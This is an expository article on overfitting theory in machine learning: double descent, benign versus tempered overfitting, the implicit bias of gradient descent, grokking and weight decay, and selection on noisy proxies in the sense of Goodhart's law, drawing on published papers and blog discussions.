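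The small model does best because it already contains the whole true rule, so extra capacity doesn't help. Hastie and colleagues change this in two ways. In one version, the answers also depend on features that the model lacks. These missing features add error directly and also act as extra noise, and a larger model includes some of them. If the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + g), the excess error at the five ratios in the table becomes about 7.7, 35, 36, 6.0 and 4.6. The best model is now beyond the threshold, but its error is only slightly below the 5 that comes from predicting 0, and the error rises again for larger g.

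The other change, which has a much stronger effect, is to make the answer depend on a small number of hidden quantities (20 in the plots) and to make every feature a noisy measurement of them. Each additional feature then helps average out the measurement errors. Beyond the threshold, the test error now keeps falling as features are added and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features, as Belkin and colleagues had found with random features on handwritten digits.

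In this version, the best ridge penalty for a very large model is also zero. The result that the best penalty for noisy data is always positive assumes that inputs vary equally in every direction, so it doesn't hold here.

### How weak features can replace a penalty

For example, a model might be trained on 100 examples, each with five strong features of variance 1 that determine the answer and 10,000 weak features of variance 0.001 that are irrelevant to it. Each example's weak features act as a tag for that example. The dot product of a tag with itself is about 10, while the dot product of two different examples' tags is typically about 0.1 in size, because its terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The model can therefore use a training example's tag to correct its answer on that example while barely changing its other answers.

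A new example has its own tag, which picks up about 1% of each of the 100 corrections. These contributions have random signs, so their sum is about a tenth the size of a typical training error, which when squared is about 1% of the noise variance.

The tags also shrink the coefficients of the strong features. They add about 10 to the diagonal of the matrix that compares the training examples with one another, as a ridge penalty of λ = 10 would. The strong features therefore get nearly the same coefficients as in ridge regression, about 9% too small, and the tags fit the remaining error. The model fits every wrong answer, but its predictions on new inputs are nearly the same as those of a regularized model that fits none of the wrong answers exactly.

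This arrangement can fail in two ways. With only 200 weak features, the tags of different examples would overlap too much, and the noise would affect new predictions. With 10,000 weak features of variance 0.01, the built-in penalty would be 100, which would halve the coefficients of the strong features.

### The benign overfitting theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this picture into a theorem. They measure how much the inputs vary along each of their independent directions and list the variances in decreasing order, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on. Two effective ranks describe what remains after removing the k strongest directions:

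rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …) / vₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

These ranks are unrelated to the r² above. If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. If one direction accounts for nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant. The boundary between strong and weak directions is then the first point where the remaining directions can absorb the noise in n examples.

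The theorem assumes a linear true rule and inputs built from independent components without heavy tails. For Gaussian noise of variance s², if k* is at least a certain fixed fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a fixed fraction of s². Otherwise, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess error ≤ c‖β‖²v₁ · max{ √(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(t/n) } + c·t·s² · (k*/n + n/R)

Here β contains the true coefficients, R is Rₖ at k = k*, t is log(1/δ) and c is a constant. The bound holds when t is small compared with n. The first term bounds the error in recovering the signal, and the second bounds the error caused by noise. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the expected excess error is at least (s²/c)(k*/n + n/R), so the noise term is correct up to constant factors.

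Interpolation is benign when r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all go to zero. This means the data must have far fewer strong directions than examples, and far more weak directions than examples, with roughly similar variance among the weak ones. The total variance of the weak directions must also be small enough that they don't drown out the strong ones. In the example with tags, k*/n is 0.05, n/R is 0.01 and r₀/n is 0.15. The independent features of Hastie and colleagues fail the last requirement. At g = 5, n/R is 0.2, so the fitted noise has little effect on predictions, but r₀/n is 5, so most of the signal is lost too.

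These requirements are hard to meet if the distribution of the data stays fixed while n grows. With infinitely many directions, variances that fall as 1/k² or a faster power never qualify. They have to fall like 1/(k logᵝ k) with β above 1, which is barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples, so the theorem mainly covers problems of that kind. Bartlett and colleagues add that it does not apply directly to neural networks, because even very wide networks, which are approximately linear in their parameters, violate the assumption of independent components.

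Different training methods favor different exact solutions, and two papers extend the theory to other ways of choosing among them. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, minimize a sum of q-th powers instead of a sum of squares, for any q above 1. They derive sufficient conditions for benign overfitting and stress that the signal should line up with the strong features. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that outside the sum-of-squares case, whether benign overfitting occurs can depend heavily on whether the data are Gaussian. Hastie and colleagues connect their formulas to neural networks by assuming that Gaussian inputs with the same covariances would give the same test error. That assumption may be unsafe for training methods that minimize some other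 norm.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that most interpolating methods used in practice do not overfit benignly. They classify methods by the limit of the test error as the number of examples grows, with the noise level fixed.

| Class | Limit in regression | Limit in classification | Interpolating methods in the class |
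|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The unavoidable error | The unavoidable error | Averaging with weights that become infinite at each training example |
| Tempered | Higher, but finite | Between the unavoidable error and guessing | Nearest neighbour; joining the points with straight lines |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | The same as guessing | Polynomials with as many coefficients as examples; other models at the double descent peak |

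Nearest-neighbour classification is the tempered method whose error is easiest to calculate. It gives each new input the label of the most similar training example, so it fits its training data perfectly. Suppose there are two classes, the input determines the true class, and each recorded label has a 10% chance of being flipped. With enough data, the nearest training example almost always has the same true class as the new input. The prediction then disagrees with the new example's recorded label only if exactly one of the two labels is flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. A perfect classifier would still be wrong 10% of the time, because it can't predict the flips, and more data doesn't close this eight-point gap. Measured against the true classes, nearest-neighbour classification is wrong 10% of the time, the same rate at which the training labels were flipped.

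Taking a majority vote of the three nearest examples reduces the 18% to about 12.2%, but the method no longer fits every training label. A method can also average and still fit them all. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies a rule that weights every training label by one over its distance raised to a power β. The weight becomes infinite at the training example itself, so the fit is exact. The paper proves that the rule is tempered whenever β is greater than the number of input dimensions, and that the added error depends on the noise level. The rule is benign when β equals the number of dimensions, because distant examples then have enough weight to outweigh a wrong label nearby. The fitted function has a narrow spike at each mislabeled example, and new inputs rarely land on one, although someone choosing the inputs could aim for them.

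Mallinar and colleagues found all three classes within kernel regression, which is linear regression on a large or infinite set of features computed from the input. Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel regression. If the variance of the kth feature falls as 1/kᵅ, with α above 1, and the regression has no penalty, the test error tends to αs², where s² is the unavoidable error. An exponent of 1.1 therefore adds 10% to the unavoidable error, and an exponent of 2 doubles it.

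The effective ranks explain why overfitting is tempered when the variances follow a power law. In that case rₖ is roughly k/(α − 1), so it reaches bn only when k is about (α − 1)bn. This k is a fixed fraction of n, so k*/n does not go to zero as n grows. For the Gaussian kernel, the variances fall faster than any power, so there are too few weak directions to absorb the noise and overfitting is catastrophic. Any fixed positive penalty makes kernel regression benign, but it then no longer interpolates. The calculation relies on an approximate formula from statistical physics, which agreed closely with simulations.

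The excess error also depends on the number of input dimensions, d. For the Laplace kernel, and for the kernel that corresponds to a common type of very wide network, α is 1 + 1/d. The excess error is then about s²/d, so the overfitting is always tempered, but it can add little error when the data is high-dimensional.

### A perfect training score says nothing about the cost

Nearest neighbour, a Gaussian kernel and a benign interpolator all have a training error of zero. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, shows that they also memorize the same amount of noise. When 10% of labels are flipped, each label contains about 0.47 bits that the input does not determine, and every interpolating classifier has to store all of them. The classifiers differ in how much of this noise affects their predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures this with expressed information,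 the entropy of the prediction for a given input when the model is retrained on fresh samples. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction.

In Nikolaou's main example, the label depends on one feature with eight values, and the other 16 features are irrelevant. Label flips make an error of 15% unavoidable. Five methods each reached a training error of 0.1% on 4,096 examples.

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error (percentage points) |
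|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1 |

Nikolaou built the first method to show that fitting noisy data exactly can be harmless. It keeps the training set as a lookup table and returns the stored label for any input it has seen. For every other input, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the informative feature. The lookup table makes the training score perfect without affecting predictions on new inputs, which are good because of the vote.

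Even benign overfitting leaves a gap between the proxy, training accuracy, and the goal, accuracy on new data. The first method scores almost 100% on its training data and about 85% on new data. Fitting the training data this closely has not hurt its accuracy on new data. But all five methods are tied on training accuracy, so it no longer helps anyone choose among them, and selecting more strongly for it would achieve nothing.

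Nikolaou chose among candidate models by training each one on two separate halves of the data and preferring the one whose two versions agreed most on new inputs. Measuring this agreement requires no further labels. On 15 real datasets with added label noise, the resulting choices had 60% less regret (extra error compared with the best candidate) than choices based on held-out labels. However, agreement cannot reveal mistakes that nearly all retrained versions share, which are also part of excess error. The method fails when models are too rigid to represent the true rule, or when labels are wrong more often in one direction than the other.

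### Where trained networks fall

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. When the network was trained until it fitted every label, its error on correctly labeled test images settled above zero as the dataset grew, and rose with the share of flipped labels. In their classification experiments, the error approached the share of flipped labels, so flipping 10% of the labels made about 10% of predictions wrong, as with nearest neighbour. Even a three-layer network failed to learn that the answer is always 1 when a small share of its labels were wrong. These results suggest that networks trained to interpolation are tempered.

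Networks that were stopped early came close to being benign. On photographs of house numbers, ResNets stopped at their best point had low test error even at considerable noise levels, and that error approached zero with more data. When the same networks were trained to interpolation, their test error quickly settled into a roughly linear relationship with the noise level. The datasets were all of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks might be benign or catastrophic on other tasks.

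Theory offers little reason to expect better from networks in general. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks require the inputs to have many more dimensions than there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image and 50,000 training images, so such proofs would not cover it. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error of interpolating networks when an adversary has altered a fixed share of the training labels. Part of the network represents the true rule, and extra width memorizes the altered examples. The bound includes a term proportional to the share of altered labels, and more data does not remove that term, though the actual error might be lower than the bound.

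Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) report contrary evidence in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*. They trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars that were each randomly labeled cat or dog, and tested them on new cats and dogs. In shallow networks and models with fixed features, test error eventually rose as training continued and the model memorized the cars. In larger and deeper convolutional networks, test error hardly rose, and test performance was best after the network had fitted every random label. The results were similar when the randomly labeled images were cats and dogs instead of cars.

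The two studies address slightly different questions. A network could be tempered and still gain nothing from early stopping if its error stays above the unavoidable level throughout training. Still, early stopping helped deep networks a great deal on house numbers but not on cats and dogs. The studies differ in dataset, architecture and how they varied the amount of data, and no experiment has yet isolated the cause of the discrepancy.

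Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analyzed a kernel model in which interpolation can be optimal. A fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The kernel has a linear part, with strength μ₁², that learns the rule, and a nonlinear part, with strength μ², that provides the room to memorize. In high dimensions the nonlinear part acts as a built-in ridge penalty of relative size μ²/μ₁², much as the tags did. The best value of this ratio is

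π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

which is about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random. If the kernel's ratio is below this value, its built-in penalty is too weak, and stopping early improves the result. If the ratio is above it, the penalty is already too strong, and stopping early would only make matters worse. A kernel with exactly the right ratio interpolates every label and has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family, whenever training stops.

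The amount of data does not affect where this boundary lies. Training too long can also do little harm. For one kernel with a ratio of about 1.9, early stopping helps only when more than 26% of the labels are random, and the gains Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report are mostly a few tenths of a percentage point. But their kernel's features are fixed before training starts, while a deep network learns its features from the same noisy data. They leave open how training would give a network features with a similarly favorable balance.

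## What keeps improving after the training error reaches zero

After a classifier labels every training example correctly, training can still lower its loss, depending on the loss function. With squared loss, a model that reproduces every answer exactly has a loss of zero, and gradient descent stops. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, gradient descent keeps changing the parameters and lowering the loss after every label is right.

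### Squared loss: the starting point decides

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, uses a very small example. A model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and should learn to add its two inputs, but its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. It fits that example perfectly whenever

w₁ + w₂ = 2

The model adds every pair of numbers correctly only when w₁ = w₂ = 1. Both inputs in the training example equal 1, so gradient descent changes the two weights by the same amount at each step, and the difference between them never changes. The table shows the final weights from three starting points. Its last column gives the expected squared error on new sums whose inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

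| Start (w₁, w₂) | End (w₁, w₂) | Sum of squared weights | Error on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | (2.5, −0.5) | 6.5 | 4.5 |

All three solutions have zero training loss. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data equally well. Here, gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution, which happens to be correct. If the true rule had been y = 2x₂, gradient descent would have found it from (−1, 1) but not from zero.

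Making the model larger changes which weights training reaches, even though the loss stays the same. Suppose the model also receives a second copy of x₂, with its own weight. If all three weights start at zero, they each end at 2/3, so x₂ now counts twice as much as x₁. The error on new sums rises from 0 to about 0.22. If the true rule were y = 2x₂, the same change would reduce the error from 2 to about 0.89.

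*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) shows that in linear regression with more parameters than examples, the starting coefficients permanently affect the solution. Below the interpolation threshold, training eventually erases their effect. In a case from Hastie and colleagues with twice as many parameters as examples, the minimum-norm solution had an excess error of 3.5. Random starting coefficients as large as the true ones would raise it to 6, by Li and Goldenfeld's formula.

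### Cross-entropy: the loss never reaches zero

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so m is positive when the prediction is right. Doubling every weight of a linear model doubles every m without changing any prediction. The loss on a correctly classified example still falls, for example from 0.127 at m = 2 to 0.018 at m = 4. Gradient descent can always lower the loss by making the weights larger, so they grow without limit.

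Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction the weights take as they grow. They studied linear models on data that some linear rule can classify perfectly. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly, if at all

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example an m of at least 1. The boundary that ŵ draws between the classes lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, a distance known as the margin. The reason is that each example pulls on the weights with a force of roughly e⁻ᵐ. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary come to supply nearly all of the pull, and the starting weights become negligible. With this loss, then, every starting point leads to the same boundary. The optimizer still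 matters: in one of their tests, Adam settled on a different boundary from gradient descent.

The drift toward the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow. After t training steps, the remaining distance shrinks like 1/log t, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes until about step one million, and by then the loss has fallen a thousandfold.

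Test loss can rise during this drift even as test accuracy improves. If the final boundary puts a test example on the wrong side, its m becomes more negative as the weights grow, so its loss keeps increasing. Suppose a model gets 12 of 100 test images wrong, with m = 1 on the correct ones and m = −1 on the others. Its average loss is 0.43. If further training leaves only 9 wrong but scales the scores up tenfold, to m = 10 and m = −10, the average loss rises to 0.90.

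Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization.

| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by over a quarter. But most of the fall in validation error came before the training error reached zero, and the last 2,000 epochs lowered it by only 0.02 percentage points. The table is good evidence that accuracy can be maintained while held-out loss gets worse, but weak evidence that a growing margin greatly improves accuracy after interpolation.

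The theorem covers linear models and a few special cases of deep networks. *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods in machine learning, cites Lyu and Li's later extension to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also found that the margin kept growing after interpolation in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR.

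Soudry and colleagues advise engineers to use the validation error rate to decide when to stop training, because a rising validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse. That is true if users only need the label. If they rely on the model's stated probabilities, a network that is wrong with 99.99% confidence is worse than one wrong with 60% confidence, and the rising loss measures that harm.

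### Held-out loss and human preference

OpenAI saw a similar divergence when it built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate answers written by people, using about 13,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the model's loss on held-out answers began to rise after one epoch, but that further epochs improved both the reward model's score and human ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI trained for 16 epochs and picked the final model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts.

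The held-out loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact words a person wrote. Most prompts have many good answers, so a model that becomes very confident in one phrasing has a high loss whenever the person chose another, even if readers like the model's answer just as much. Soudry and colleagues describe a similar growth in confidence, although their theorem does not cover a language model writing whole answers.

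The model was overfitting by the usual definition, but longer training kept making people more likely to prefer its answers, which was the goal. Held-out loss is also a proxy for that goal, though a closer one than training loss.

Overfitting did cause harm elsewhere in the same project. To train the reward model, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each answer appeared in several comparisons. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the comparisons from each prompt together solved the problem and improved held-out accuracy and loss.

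### Grokking and weight decay

In some tasks, accuracy on new examples stays near chance long after a network has fitted its training data, then climbs to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this behavior in *Grokking*. They trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the table's structure from the examples.

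For division, with half the table as training data, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy took almost a million steps to reach the same level and improved very little before step 100,000. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell, a double descent over training time. The tables contain no wrong answers, so label noise did not contribute.

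The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is longest when the data is barely sufficient. In a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, when training used 25–30% of the table of all combinations, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger shares of the table, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together.

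Weight decay has a strong effect on grokking. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed, compared with most of the other changes to training that they tried. Musat explains how it could work, using the example of learning to add from 1 + 1 = 2. Training now minimizes

squared error + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

where λ is small. From a start at (−1, 1), the weights reach about (0, 2) in roughly ten steps. Over the next few hundred steps they slide along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 until they are close to (1, 1). The squared error only pushes the weights toward the line, so even a weak penalty controls their movement along it. Musat proves a version of this for smooth networks with squared loss, in the limit of very weak weight decay. After memorization, training shrinks the weights as fast as it can while continuing to fit every example.

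In this picture, weight decay gives training a second objective, to keep the weights small, and training can still make progress on it after the training error reaches zero. Test accuracy rises if the solution with small weights also follows the general rule.

Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking, though. Power and colleagues used none in their division run, to show how late generalization can begin. But *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that a one-layer transformer did not grok without it.

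In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) give a likely explanation for the conflicting results. They found that once training accuracy reaches 100%, gradient steps mostly scale up the network's outputs, as in the linear case. When the score for the correct class leads the others by roughly 16, standard 32-bit arithmetic starts rounding the loss on that example to exactly zero. Learning can then stop before the network has learned the general rule. This happens sooner with smaller training sets.

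Prieto and colleagues prevented the rounding errors by replacing the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly. Their networks then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scales the outputs, and the networks generalized without a long delay. Shrinking the weights is therefore one way to reach the general rule, but not the only one.

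Too much weight decay prevents learning altogether. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with 12,000 parameters to add modulo 10, using 80% of the addition table.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

Power and colleagues used a weight decay of 1 in most of their experiments, with good results, so the right amount depends on the network and the task. Training for longer can also make generalization worse. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes work by Prakash and Martin in which networks that had already generalized stopped doing so late in very long runs.

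### "Likelihood descent" and "prior descent"

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more general account in a blog post, *Inductive biases stick around*. It uses the Bayesian rule for weighing hypotheses:

log posterior = log likelihood + log prior + constant

The likelihood measures how well a hypothesis fits the data, and the prior measures how plausible it was beforehand. Hubinger imagines a training process that always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior from a growing set. At first, the chosen hypotheses fit the data better and better, and near the interpolation threshold they also fit the noise. He calls this stage "likelihood descent". Once some hypotheses fit the data perfectly, the likelihood cannot increase further, so enlarging the set can only improve the choice by adding hypotheses with a higher prior. He calls this second stage "prior descent".

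Hubinger takes a neural network's prior to be the implicit preference that comes from its architecture and from training by gradient descent. He assumes that this is roughly a preference for simplicity. If so, among models with zero training error, larger ones would be simpler than smaller ones. He uses this conclusion in an argument about AI risk.

Linear regression only partly fits this account. In Hastie and colleagues' simplest case, the fitted coefficients keep shrinking past the threshold, as they would under a prior that favors small coefficients, but test error eventually rises again. Coefficients with a higher prior probability predict better only if the prior suits the task.

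One reader objected in the comments that double descent disappears with early stopping, which engineers normally use. The reader thought that larger models and better implicit preferences both improve performance smoothly at every size, with no switch from one to the other. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments mostly support the point about early stopping, except for their result for ResNet18s on CIFAR-100.

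Another commenter noted that the prior should matter in the first stage too, because the process always selects by posterior. A Bayesian learner with a good prior might never fit the noise. Ridge regression is evidence for this, because its penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, and the peak in test error vanishes when the penalty is set correctly for the noise. Double descent therefore requires a training process that gives the prior too little weight before the threshold, and one reply suggests that current machine learning does this.

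A third objection is that a "simple" function can mean either a smooth one or one with a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth. Penalizing the squared size of the weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while storing the weights with fewer digits shortens the description without making the function smoother. The shrinking coefficients in linear regression are evidence for smoothness, but Hubinger's argument about AI risk depends on short descriptions.

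### Two ways of adding parameters

Hubinger's account treats model size as a single scale with two stages. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), argue that this scale is misleading, at least outside deep learning. They repeated three of Belkin and colleagues' experiments and found that the model-size axis in each combined two different ways of adding parameters, one after the other.

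Decision trees are the clearest case, because Belkin and colleagues' axis counted leaves first and then trees. Curth and colleagues varied leaves and trees separately. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gave a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only reduced the error. The peak appeared where the axis switched from leaves to trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it. Gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, gave similar results.

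In linear regression on random features, the effect of adding features changes automatically under the minimum-norm solution. With 10,000 training examples, the regression fits one coefficient per feature until there are 10,000 features. Curth and colleagues prove that beyond this point, the minimum-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares on just 10,000 combinations of the features. Extra features improve those combinations but don't add more of them. By varying the number of combinations and the number of extra features separately, they could put a peak in test error wherever they liked, or produce several. Test error could even descend a second time in models that never interpolated their data.

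They also propose a different measure of size. All of these methods predict a weighted sum of the training answers, Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ, where the weight sᵢ(x) depends on the input x. With n training examples, the effective number of parameters is

p = n × the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs

Averaging the 10 nearest neighbors gives each a weight of 1/10, so with 1,000 training examples the effective number of parameters, p, is 100. Copying the single nearest neighbor gives a p of 1,000. On the training inputs, an interpolating regression always has p equal to n, the number of training examples, because each prediction copies its own training answer. On new inputs, p falls as the number of features grows past the interpolation threshold. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against p on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

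This supports the textbook curve less than it might seem to. If the noise has the same variance in every answer, the variance of a prediction is that noise variance times Σ sᵢ(x)², so p is the prediction variance on a different scale. We would expect error to rise with variance eventually. Also, p is unknown until the model has been fitted, and an engineer who keeps adding features will still see the peak. The analysis does establish that adding features past the threshold doesn't continue whatever was causing the harm before it.

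### What this leaves open for deep networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, and it is less obvious what the two ways of adding parameters would be when an engineer widens every layer. A follow-up paper, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024), extended their measure to neural networks. It approximates each training step as a small linear change and adds up the steps, which again makes every prediction approximately a weighted sum of the training labels. In both double descent and grokking, the paper found that the unusual test curves coincided with a gap between the effective number of parameters on training inputs and on new ones. This evidence is correlational, and the calculation probably takes too much computation for very large networks.

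Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that one principle, a soft inductive bias, covers both neural networks and simpler models. Under this principle, a model should be able to represent almost anything but should prefer simpler solutions among those that fit. Wilson's example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. In his tests, this polynomial did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial, whatever the amount of data or the complexity of the true curve.

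Wilson supports this with a decades-old type of guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained model, given its architecture. The number of parameters does not appear. A network that has memorized random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images needs at least 166,000 bits, which makes the right-hand side greater than 1, so the formula promises nothing. For a network with millions of parameters trained on the real labels, Wilson cites a related bound that guarantees an error of at most 16.6%.

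The formula is much less informative about benign overfitting. Every classifier that interpolates noisy labels has to store the noise. With 50,000 examples, two classes and 10% of labels flipped, storing it takes about 23,000 bits, and the formula then allows a gap of 40 percentage points. Its guarantee is no better for a benign interpolator than for nearest neighbor, although the two have different test errors.

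Wilson attributes the second descent to flat solutions, whose parameters can change slightly without much effect on the training loss. He argues that as a network grows, flat solutions fill a larger share of the space of good fits, and that they tend to be more compressible. He measures flatness by counting the directions in which the loss rises steeply, and reports that this count falls during the second descent in both a ResNet18 and a linear model. Curth and colleagues object that the count does not fall past the threshold in linear regression and so cannot explain double descent there. The two sides may be describing different cases, since each feature in Wilson's linear model was a noisy copy of the answer.

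Wilson also argues that the optimizer's bias can help a network generalize but isn't necessary. He cites experiments in which researchers drew network parameters at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Many researchers, however, credit gradient descent with finding solutions that generalize. For logistic regression, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the maximum-margin result to attribute good test performance to gradient descent.

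The equation w₁ + w₂ = 2 shows how this is possible. Suppose we draw both weights from a bell curve centered on zero and keep only pairs that add up to 2. These pairs scatter around (1, 1), and their differences follow the same distribution as before. Gradient descent from starting weights drawn from the same bell curve also preserves the differences, so it produces the same scatter. In this problem, the preference for small weights comes entirely from where the weights start.

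In deep networks, the optimizer seems to make some difference. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that training with smaller batches of examples led to flatter solutions and lowered test error by 1.61 percentage points compared with large batches. The effect is modest and comes from small experiments, and it is consistent with Wilson's view that the optimizer helps but isn't essential. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward compressible solutions.

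## Random error in a proxy: when harder selection helps and when it hurts

The remaining meaning of "more optimization" is selection strength, as when a university admits only the applicants with the best test scores or a developer keeps the best of 1,000 chatbot answers. The simplest model of such a choice treats the proxy as the goal plus random error:

M = G + error

M is a candidate's score, G is its true value, and the error is the difference between them. In the basic version, the error is independent of G, so good and bad candidates draw their errors from the same distribution. Selection gets stronger when more candidates compete for one place, or when the chooser accepts a smaller top fraction of the candidates. If optimizing a proxy harder always harmed the goal eventually, it should do so in this case too.

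### Normal error inflates the score, but the goal keeps rising

Suppose G and the error each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. They contribute equally to the differences in M, so a candidate's G is on average half its M. The table shows what to expect from the candidate with the highest M.

| Number of candidates | Score M of the winner | True value G of the winner | G if the chooser could see it |
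|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner's score is always about twice its true value, and the gap grows from 1.09 to 2.29. This is the optimizer's curse, and anyone who trusted the scores would be disappointed. But the winner's true value also keeps rising, so someone who wants high G should look at as many candidates as possible. The returns diminish quickly, and a million candidates would raise G only to about 3.44.

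M does become a worse measure under selection. Its correlation with G is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by M, because those candidates have similar scores and differ mainly in their errors. This fits the familiar wording of Goodhart's law, but the weaker correlation does no harm here.

Choosing among finished neural networks by their accuracy on held-out images is close to this case. Held-out accuracy is an average over many examples, so its error is small and nearly normal. With 10,000 images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. If 1,000 equally good networks had independent errors of this size, the one with the highest score would look about one percentage point better than it was. Training error fits this case less well, because training has adjusted each network to the same examples that determine its score.

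### The difficulty of building a harmful example

The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* looks for a simple model in which optimizing something close to the goal gives worse results than not optimizing at all. Scott Garrabrant, co-author of the four-way classification of Goodhart effects, had raised the problem in another post, *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*. The obvious approach, adding a random function to the goal, fails. John Maxwell explained why in a reply to Garrabrant. If the noise is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, the highest-scoring candidate will tend to have both high noise and a high true value. *Constructing Goodhart* concludes that without much stronger assumptions "there is no Goodhart effect".

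In the post's harmful case, the harm comes from trade-offs instead of noise. In an old story, Soviet planners judged nail factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Buying more machines affects only the number, so the number is a good proxy for that decision. But a smaller mould produces more nails by making each one smaller, so a factory that maximizes only the number will choose a mould that is too small.

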